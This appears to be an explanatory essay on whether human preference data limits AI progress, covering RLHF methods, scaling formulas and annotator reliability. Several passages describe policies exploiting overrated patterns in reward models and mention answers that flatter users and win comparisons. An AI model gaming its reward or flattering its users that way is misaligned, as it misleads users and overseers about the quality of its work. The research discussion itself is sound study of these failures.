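# Is human feedback a data bottleneck for AI capabilities?

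## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what would make it a data bottleneck?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. This works when someone can specify how to calculate the reward, as with the score in a video game. Nobody has a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, but most people can read two replies and pick the better one, so RLHF bases the reward on such choices.

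RLHF is best known for its use on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its competitors. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large amount of text. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006, it fills in George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1 with RLHF and other additional training, gives Bush's name and dates in office, then stops.

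Each choice between two replies takes a person's time. Developers now want language-model agents, which carry out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results. If agents can improve only with a steady supply of human judgments, that supply might determine how fast they improve, and governments and other overseers might be able to monitor it.

### From comparisons to a trained model

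*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the method that most later work built on. The researchers, at OpenAI, started with the pretrained model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT.

The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate example answers written by a team of about 40 contractors, using about 13,000 prompts. This gave them a starting policy, meaning a model seen as a rule that gives each possible output a probability.

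The researchers then sampled several outputs for each prompt and asked a contractor to rank them, between four and nine at a time. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so four outputs yield 6 and nine yield 36. The dataset's 33,000 prompts therefore yield at least about 200,000 comparisons. This count overstates how much information they contain, because comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled the comparisons as if they were independent, the model they were training overfitted in a single pass through the data, so they had to treat all the comparisons from one prompt as a single unit.

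The model in question was the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. To train it, one needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers, r is the score, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers the first answer. If the scores are 2 and 1, then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ is about 2.72. Dividing 7.39 by their sum gives about 0.73, so the first answer has a 73% chance of being preferred. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%.

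Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked the answer with the score of 2, and 1.31 if they picked the other. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them.

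In the last step the policy writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. The objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The policy under training is π, and π_ref is the model it started as. KL divergence measures how far the two have moved apart: it is the average, over answers that the new policy gives, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and it equals zero when they are identical. The number β sets the price of moving. Take a prompt with only two possible answers, scored 2 and 1, which the starting model gives equally often. With no penalty the best policy gives the first answer every time. With β = 1 it gives the first answer 73% of the time, with β = 10 about 52%, and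 with β = 0.1 more than 99.9%. (The optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by e raised to r/β, then rescales.)

The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to a limited number of judgments. Training too hard against it produces overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse.

In this pipeline the contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the outputs and wrote some of the prompts for both. The final step used 31,000 prompts and no human labels, since the reward model scored the outputs instead. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the cycle, collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model on them. As the policy changes, its answers differ more and more from the ones that people have judged, so each new model can require new judgments.

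### A method designed to save human time

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) developed the modern form of the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Reinforcement learning systems of that time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for a person to reward every moment. The researchers estimated that they had to reduce the amount of human feedback required by several orders of magnitude before the approach was practical, and they used a learned reward model to do so.

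In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. An average comparison took three to five seconds. The simulated robot experiments used 700 comparisons per task, and all the experiments with real people took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task. The feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand. These amounts are very small, but they depend on clips that a person can judge at a glance.

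RLHF reached language models later. Paul Christiano, the lead author of the earlier work, recalls in his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. Language models were weak then, so at least in 2017 the obstacle seems to have been the pretrained model more than any lack of people to judge its outputs. A team at OpenAI finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, followed by work on summarization and then InstructGPT. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in late 2022, it said it had used the same training method as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in data collection.

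InstructGPT's results gave human feedback its reputation. Contractors preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. Judged by contractors' preferences on prompts from OpenAI's customers, human work on a few tens of thousands of prompts outweighed a hundredfold difference in model size. But on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, RLHF initially made the model worse than GPT-3, and the researchers had to mix pretraining text back into the last step to recover most of the loss.

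RLHF also makes up a smaller share of training than it used to. Lambert describes it as one component of post-training, everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Developers now use it alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as comparing an answer to a maths problem with the known solution.

### When a shortage of data is a bottleneck

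Human feedback data is a bottleneck if a developer with a little more money or staff time would make more progress by spending it on collecting more of that data than on compute or better algorithms. Wanting more feedback isn't enough, because almost any developer would accept more if it were free. Whether data is the bottleneck may differ between tasks and change from one year to the next.

InstructGPT's main comparison is between a model trained with human feedback and one trained without it, so it does not settle whether feedback was a bottleneck, even in 2022. Settling that would require comparing the gain from a second set of 33,000 ranked prompts with the gain from spending the same money on a larger model.

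Data, compute and algorithms are also hard to separate as inputs to AI progress. Developers now use models to write training data, which turns a shortage of data into a demand for compute. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, cites some guesses that data generation takes up around 20% of AI companies' compute. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, concedes that better data may account for a large part of what researchers measure as gains in algorithmic efficiency. Some new algorithms only help in larger training runs with more compute and more data. If progress stalls because compute cannot grow fast enough for such runs, the Forethought article counts that as a compute bottleneck, since it would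 arise whatever the state of the data.

A shortage can take different forms, and Forethought separates them under three names, crediting the breakdown to Herbie Bradley:

- **Quantity** is a lack of more data of a kind the developer already has, such as further coding problems at the same level of difficulty.
- **Quality** is a lack of data that teaches the same skills at a higher standard, such as step-by-step solutions by experts to hard maths problems.
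- **Coverage** is a lack of data on knowledge or skills that the existing data does not contain at all. One example is a record of how an expert builds a financial model in a spreadsheet, when earlier data showed only the finished spreadsheets.

Distinguishing between shortages of quantity, quality and coverage matters for human feedback because the remedies differ. A developer that needs more feedback can hire more people like its current judges. If it needs better feedback, it can use more careful or more expert judges, or give them more time per judgment. If it needs broader coverage, it must find tasks that nobody has judged yet, which hiring alone does not supply.

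InstructGPT's data had gaps in coverage. Nearly half of its ranked prompts (45.6%) asked the model to generate some text, and most of the rest were open questions, brainstorming and chat. Over 96% of the dataset was in English. None of the named categories involved an agent using tools to work through a task. Such a gap is harmless if training on other tasks carries over to the missing ones. Ouyang and colleagues found that this sometimes happened. Their model followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although it had seen very few examples of either. Whether missing coverage is a bottleneck therefore depends on how well models generalise, which cannot be measured by counting the missing tasks.

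### Two claims about human feedback

People who call human feedback a bottleneck may mean either of two things. The first is that more or better human judgments would improve the capabilities of language-model agents faster than more of any other input would. The second is a safety claim, that the need to collect those judgments makes progress slow and visible enough for overseers to respond.

The capability claim is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that feedback makes models more useful. In a reply to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter argued that RLHF was roughly the only thing separating ChatGPT from GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. On this view, RLHF had removed a commercial bottleneck. Christiano answered that training on good example dialogues, without reinforcement learning, would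 have had a very similar effect. He attributed ChatGPT's success to a chat interface that anyone could use and to the public not having noticed how good language models already were. Neither claimed that human comparisons had taught the model to do much that it couldn't do before. Lambert takes a middle position, that training on preferences mostly shapes style and brings a smaller gain in capabilities.

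The safety claim needs more support, since it is a chain of separate premises:

1. Agents need human feedback in order to improve.
2. Nothing else can replace it.
3. Developers cannot collect it quickly.
4. Outsiders can see them collecting it.
5. Those outsiders can act in time.

No known publication makes this whole argument. It is reconstructed from premises that different authors hold, often for other purposes. The closest published version is the Transformer article subtitled "And that could be a good thing", which covers the slowness and its benefit but does not argue that anyone outside the companies could watch.

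Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay on AI risk, *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, partly supports the claim that human feedback is needed. She describes "human feedback on diverse tasks" as the most straightforward route to very powerful AI that she could imagine working with little new technique. A model would learn many hard tasks at once through reinforcement learning, from software development to forecasting. But her scenario also trains the model on "other metrics of performance", and she adds that this approach is not the only one and may not work at all.

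The next two premises, that human data has no substitute and that it comes slowly, have defenders in Transformer. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to need enormous numbers of expert trajectories (full records of someone working through a task) in every field it is to master. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks gathering such records would take months or years even with an all-out effort. Peter McIntyre runs a company that builds training environments, which are simulated workplaces with tasks and a way of scoring them, and reports that a shortage of experts holds the work back. All three are talking about experts who demonstrate or design tasks, whereas RLHF relies on people who compare two outputs. Expertise could be severely scarce while comparisons remained plentiful, so evidence of a shortage of experts is not necessarily evidence of a shortage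 of comparisons.

Visibility has the weakest support. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) proposed that companies disclose how they carry out RLHF so that it can be audited, which suggests that outsiders can't already see this. They also expect cost to push companies towards collecting free feedback from their users, which would leave few outward signs because there would be no contractors to hire or suppliers to pay. Christiano argued that if developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate AI systems for longer, so progress would be slower at first and more abrupt later. If he is right, a shortage of feedback could hide what models can do and give overseers less warning.

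The sources contain more relief than argument about how much time is left to respond to AI. Transformer quotes Jeffrey Ladish, director of the research group Palisade Research, as one of the people relieved that AI progress has fallen short of the most ambitious predictions: "Thank God we have more time." The article mentions that policymakers are debating how to respond to AI, but doesn't estimate how long a response would take.

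## How much does a model gain from more preference data?

Developers collected far more comparisons once they moved RLHF from games to chatbots. The table gives counts for some well-known systems. The 2017 figures come from Christiano and colleagues. The InstructGPT figure is the minimum number of comparisons in its rankings. The rest come from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its models, which also gives counts for datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had released.

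| System | Year | Human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 2017 | 700 per task |
| Atari games | 2017 | 5,500 per game |
| OpenAI's summarization models | 2020 | 176,625 |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | at least about 200,000 |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | 166,353 |
| Llama 2-Chat | 2023 | 1,418,091 |

Few counts of preference data have been published for newer models, and the counts understate the growth in human effort. Annotators in 2017 compared short clips, whereas Meta's annotators later read conversations that averaged about four turns and 800 tokens, roughly three times the average length in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

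To see whether the later comparisons still helped, Meta's researchers trained reward models of several sizes on growing amounts of the data as it arrived. The models' accuracy at predicting annotators' choices was still rising when the researchers had used all the data, so they concluded that more annotation would help further. They also argued that, other things being equal, a better reward model leads directly to a better chat model. They stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540, because the model's own answers were by then often competitive with the ones annotators wrote, which suggested that annotators' time was better spent on comparisons.

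### Why old comparisons lose value

Meta collected its 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, chose the better one, and marked how much better it was on a four-point scale. Meta trained new reward models on these judgments, used them to improve the chat model, and then asked annotators to compare the improved model's answers. Meta produced five RLHF versions of the chat model this way.

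The researchers collected preference data in rounds because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when it scores answers unlike those it was trained on. Suppose an early chat model often ignores part of the question. Comparisons of its answers train the reward model to give such answers lower scores. Once further training has removed the fault from the chat model, the same comparisons no longer help the reward model rank its answers.

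New comparisons also become harder to learn from as the model improves. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the same answer as annotators in 80.7% of the pairs where they had rated one answer significantly better, but in only 54.7% of the pairs where they had rated the difference negligible or were unsure, which is barely better than chance. As Llama 2-Chat improved, these near-ties made up a growing share of each new batch. A comparison from a late batch therefore tends to carry less information than one from an early batch, even though it is more relevant to the current model.

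Christiano and colleagues had already found in one experiment that agents did poorly when all the feedback was gathered at the start of training, with no fresh comparisons later. On Pong, a simple tennis game, the early comparisons captured only part of what the game rewards. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same volley indefinitely.

Meta still collects in rounds. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team updated the pool of models that annotators compared on image tasks every week. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of a model for Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, which the company developed between January 2024 and September 2025. They compare the process to climbing a hill in unknown terrain. The reward model maps only the ground near the current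 position, so the team has to take new samples after every step. In week-long tests on users, seven of the eight versions that Meta released after launch raised engagement above the baseline. (Engagement is a commercial goal, and a rise in it is no sign that the model became more capable.)

The CharacterFlywheel team also had millions of real conversations at no extra cost. It tried to use predictions of user signals, such as a thumbs-up or a decision to keep chatting, as rewards. These signals were still noisy after extensive filtering, so comparisons by trained annotators remained the main source of reward for this product.

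### Overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far a developer can optimize a model against an imperfect reward model before the answers get worse. This takes far more judgments than the researchers could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project as the judge and treated its scores, which they called gold scores, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a small reward model and measured how the gold score changed.

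They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n changes nothing inside the policy, but it does change which answers come out, so it too has a KL divergence from the starting policy, equal to log n − (n−1)/n. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9. (All logarithms here are natural.)

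Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that the gain in gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The number α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Both values differ by method. For best-of-n with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers than that makes the result worse, and at d = 4 the gain is zero. If a better reward model lowers β to 0.2, the peak rises to 1.25 and moves to d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. A better reward model thus raises the best attainable quality and lets the developer optimize harder before quality falls.

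Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results with up to 1,000 answers. When they then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers, the formula predicted the results well.

They also varied the amount of data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that threshold, more data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no improvement over one pass, but a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave a much better result. Larger reward models generally improved faster with added data, although they needed about as many comparisons as small ones to pass the threshold. The researchers noted that this last result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI.

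They suspected that two reward models that predict held-out comparisons equally well would hold up equally well under optimization, whether the accuracy came from more data or from a larger model. They found weak evidence for this. If this is right, a developer short of comparisons can partly compensate by using more compute to train a larger reward model.

Their formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what repeated collection is worth. Suppose that a developer covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. One round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up k rounds gives

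$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Collecting in k rounds therefore adds βd log k. Going from one round to four takes three extra rounds and adds as much as going from four to sixteen, which takes twelve. Rounds help only with errors that come from the policy drifting away from the judged answers. They do not remove the loss from random noise in the reward model, which shows up in α. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up. Gao and colleagues did not test it, and they expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

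They found no equally clean formula for dataset size. Both α and β changed with the number of comparisons, but less regularly than with the size of the reward model.

### A formula for the number of comparisons

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed such a formula. The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the furthest that a developer allows the policy to move from its starting point.

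The researchers, at MIT, derived this from a simplified picture of the problem. Imagine a very long list of possible answers. Each has a true quality, drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Any given prompt makes a fraction p of the answers on the list suitable. Before the prompt arrives, someone picks M pairs from the list, and a judge decides which answer in each pair is better. The policy then has to choose a suitable answer, using only the prompt and the recorded comparisons. A starting policy with no information about quality gets an average answer. The gain is the expected distance above that average, and it can never exceed

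$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof has one argument for K and another for M.

K limits how much a policy can gain because improving requires moving away from the starting policy. The starting policy's choices are spread over the bell curve, with most of them near the middle. A policy whose choices average g standard deviations above the middle has to favour answers that the starting policy rarely gave, which requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2. A gain of 2σ therefore requires a divergence of at least 2, and a gain of 4σ requires at least 8. If the divergence is limited to K, a policy can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information about which answers are best.

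The argument for M starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. The data contain no information about any others, so choosing one of those others yields average quality. Of the 2M answers, only about 2pM suit the prompt. Even if the comparisons revealed the best of these, the gain could not exceed the expected value of the highest of 2pM draws from a bell curve. That value grows very slowly. On average, the highest of 10 draws is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 100 is 2.5 above, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase adds less than the one before because very high values are rare.

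Aouad and colleagues also proved that a developer can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of this ceiling when M and K are both very large. Their method takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which ranks them completely. With 100,000 comparisons, this ranks about 450 answers. The gain follows the same pattern if the judge makes random errors of the kind the Bradley–Terry model describes. The method then ranks answers by the share of their comparisons that they won, and with enough comparisons the errors average out.

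The ceiling grows slowly with more data. Suppose that p = 0.001 and that K is large enough not to matter. With 100,000 comparisons, 2pM is 200 and the ceiling is σ√(2 log 201), or about 3.3σ. With 10 million comparisons, 2pM is 20,000 and the ceiling is about 4.5σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the ceiling by a little over a third. A billion comparisons would raise it to about 5.4σ.

These are ceilings, and the actual gain may be well below them. The proof that a developer can get close to the ceiling requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which for p = 0.001 means at least 8 million comparisons. The proof doesn't cover 100,000 comparisons, so the actual improvement from collecting 10 million instead could be larger or smaller than the difference between the two ceilings.

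With a tight KL budget, extra preference data stops raising the ceiling sooner. The 4.5σ ceiling needs a K of about 10, roughly what best-of-n uses when it picks from 60,000 answers. If the developer allows a K of only 4, the ceiling is 2.8σ, and data beyond about 27,000 comparisons doesn't raise it. Aouad and colleagues advise developers to increase the KL budget in step with log(pM), because a smaller budget limits improvement and a larger one risks overoptimization. Under this rule, ten times as much data justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

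### How well the formula fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a larger version of the 2022 experiment. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, used a small language model to generate 600 answers to each, and paired these into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

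To measure the gain, the researchers used 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. Each trained reward model picked the best of N answers, for many values of N up to 8,192, and they recorded the highest average gold score its picks reached at any N. They repeated the test with exponential tilting, which reweights the starting policy's answers towards those with high scores and approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In some runs they also sampled the judge's choices from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed about a third of the labels.

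The researchers fitted four curves to the results from ten dataset sizes. The table shows R² for four of their settings. R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so a value of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Reward model | Labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
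| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The R² of 97% to 99% in the paper's abstract covers only the runs with exact labels. With noisy labels, R² ranges from 94.7% to 96.3%. The evidence for √log M over log M is mixed. For the smallest reward model, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two, and log M fitted the noisy labels very slightly better. For the two larger reward models with exact labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

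Under either formula, each extra comparison adds less as the data grows, so it hardly matters for the question of bottlenecks which one is right. If the gain follows log M, doubling the data adds the same amount whether that takes 1,000 extra comparisons or a million. If it follows √log M, each doubling adds less than the one before.

The experiment has several limits:

- **Simulated preferences.** The judge was a model, and its errors in the noisy runs were random. People can make systematic errors, which do not average out.
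- **Pairs fixed in advance.** All the comparisons came from one unchanging model. A developer that collects in rounds, as Meta did, compares answers from a model that has already improved, so its M comparisons might achieve more than the formula allows.
- **No policy training.** Best-of-N and tilting only select among answers that the starting model can already write. Reinforcement learning could in principle find answers that almost never appear in a sample of 8,192.
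- **A generous choice of N.** The researchers used the gold scores to find the best N for each reward model. A real developer cannot see the true quality of every answer and may stop too early or too late.

The simplified theory also ignores a reward model's main advantage, its ability to generalize. The theory treats qualities as independent, so learning that one answer is good gives no information about a similar answer that nobody has judged. In practice it often does, which could make data more useful than the theory implies. But in the experiment, gains still grew only about logarithmically, even though the reward models were free to generalize and the researchers tested them on unseen prompts and answers.

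### More prompts, bigger models and better selection

*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) includes the policy training that the 2026 experiment lacks. The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, trained more than 20 models with 9, 32 or 200 billion parameters and tested them on benchmarks, mainly in maths, science and coding.

As policies trained on more than 200,000 prompts in one experiment, their scores on maths and coding tests rose quickly at first and then almost levelled off, although the reward kept climbing. This resembles overoptimization, except that quality stalled instead of falling. Increasing the number of answers the policy wrote to each prompt from one to four helped in most cases, and further increases helped less.

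Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. With a reward model of 32 billion parameters, the average improvement fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues had seen the same tendency in much smaller models. A stronger model starts with better answers, so a fixed reward model has less to correct. If this trend continues at larger sizes, a given preference dataset becomes less valuable as pretraining improves.

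Spending more compute on the reward model brought modest gains. Before RLHF, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7 on five benchmarks. Training with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and four answers per prompt raised this to 52.3, and a 32-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 53.5. Using sixteen answers per prompt instead of four with the larger reward model added 0.1. On a test of general chat quality, the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one may have fitted the noise in human preferences.

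Adding data for the reward model looked more promising. The researchers used 11,000 maths problems and varied both the number of problems and the number of solutions to each. More of either improved results, and for a dataset of a given size, new problems helped more than extra solutions to existing ones. Adding problems kept helping up to the full set. But the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not apply to human comparisons. Using the reward model to pick the best of several answers also improved results considerably more than using it to train the policy, so training did not capture the full benefit of a good reward model. This weakens Meta's argument that a more accurate reward model leads directly to a better chat model.

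Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) tried a much larger increase in prompts in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They had one million training prompts and collected five million more, covering maths, coding, creative writing and other tasks. The larger dataset brought no improvement. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

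To find the reason, the researchers examined the scores of the new prompts. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference answer, and a score above 0.5 meant that it rated the policy's answer higher. About 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. When the researchers read the answers, they found that many of the high-scoring ones were worse than the reference, because the policy had learned patterns that the reward model overrated.

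They then kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, reasoning that these were harder for the policy and left less room for exploiting the reward model. Adding these prompts to the original million raised the larger model's overall score on a set of difficult tests from 34.0 to 35.1. Putting coding and maths prompts first in training raised it to 35.4. With both changes, the average score from human evaluators rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts instead of 10% made the results worse.

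None of these prompts required a person to compare new answers, so the ByteDance experiment does not measure the value of more preference data. It shows that inaccurate rewards can limit improvement even when prompts are plentiful. Scores improved throughout training on tasks with an automatic check, but for only about 2,100 steps with a reward model that learned from human comparisons alone. Hou and colleagues likewise suspected that inaccurate reward models were limiting their results. More comparisons can make rewards more accurate, but so can larger reward models, better judgments and automatic checks.

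### Why diminishing returns cut both ways

A logarithmic curve can support the view that human feedback holds AI back, because a developer that relied on comparisons would have to multiply its dataset for each equal gain. In the example with p = 0.001, the first 100,000 comparisons bring the ceiling to 3.3σ, and the next 9.9 million add only about 1.2σ. If people have to make all of these comparisons, each gain takes far more human work than the last.

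The same curve that makes it expensive to improve a model with more comparisons also makes it less likely that comparisons are the bottleneck, meaning the input on which a little more money would help most. Ten thousand extra comparisons raise log M by about 0.7 if the developer starts with 10,000, but by only 0.01 if it starts with a million. A developer with a million comparisons would probably gain more by spending the money on something else, such as a larger reward model or a stronger pretrained model.

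Other inputs also have diminishing returns, and none of these experiments compares them with preference data at equal cost for a modern language model. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues roughly estimated that training on one game in their Atari experiments cost about $25 for compute and about $36 for human labels at the US minimum wage. Because the two costs were already close, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further. These figures are far too old to support conclusions about current models.

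How much a model gains also depends on whether the developer already has comparisons relevant to the task. In the formula of Aouad and colleagues, p and the number of comparisons, M, appear only as a product, and the researchers describe p as a rough measure of how well judgments on some prompts carry over to others. Making comparisons ten times as relevant therefore raises the ceiling as much as collecting ten times as many. A million comparisons with p = 0.00001 give a ceiling of about 2.5σ, while 10,000 with p = 0.01 give about 3.3σ. A company with a huge collection of judged chat replies could therefore still lack data for a new kind of agent task, and a fairly small number of relevant comparisons might improve its model a lot on that task. On this evidence, human comparisons are more likely to be a bottleneck for tasks that existing data barely cover than for chat tasks, for which developers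 already have hundreds of thousands.

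## How reliable are the human judgments?

A comparison is useful for training to the extent that the annotator picked the better answer. Annotators can pick the worse one because they interpret the task differently from one another, run short of time, lack expertise, favour answers that agree with them or sound confident, or cannot check work that is too difficult for them to do themselves. Collecting more judgments averages out some of these errors but reinforces others in the model.

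### How often annotators agree

Researchers can rarely check which answer is better, so they usually measure how often two annotators make the same choice. Random guessing between two answers would produce 50% agreement. The annotators for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI project, agreed 72% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues measured 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data, and 77.3% in a separate group whose labels were not used for training. *TaP* (2025) reports close to 80% agreement on 300 samples.

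Experts with plenty of time do not necessarily agree more often. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on work from 44 occupations and asked professionals to compare the resulting documents, spreadsheets and slides with those of human experts. The average comparison took over an hour, and the graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Professional work may be harder to compare than summaries, so this doesn't show that expertise is useless.

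Some disagreement goes away when people talk. In OpenAI's summarization project, researchers agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% on the easiest, but about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. Discussion may have brought out details that one of them had missed, although people also defer to their colleagues.

Annotators disagree with themselves as well. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% where they had called one answer much better, and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small. The scale also allowed ties, so some of the changes may have been from a slight preference to a tie.

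*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) distinguishes several causes of such inconsistency. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both can be consistent and still disagree, and clearer instructions would help. Other annotators have no opinion but answer because the task requires it. Political scientists encountered this problem in the 1960s, when many people who were asked the same survey question months apart gave nearly random answers.

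Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about contested questions, such as whether an answer is harmful. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority judgment on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. They conclude that the inconsistent annotators' errors were skewed in one direction and so would not cancel out.

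### Random and systematic error

Agreement rates give a rough idea of accuracy if errors are random. Suppose that each annotator picks the better answer with probability a, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability a² + (1−a)². Solving for a gives

$$a=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

where A is the agreement rate. An agreement rate of 73% implies that each annotator is right about 84% of the time. But annotators who make the same mistake also agree with each other, so if they share errors, the formula overstates their accuracy.

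Whether annotators' errors are random or systematic affects how much a developer gains by buying more judgments. The table shows how often a majority vote picks the better answer in two invented cases. In the random case, each annotator independently picks the better answer 70% of the time. In the systematic case, the worse answer flatters the user, and each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing it.

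| Judgments per pair | Majority correct, random error | Majority correct, systematic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |

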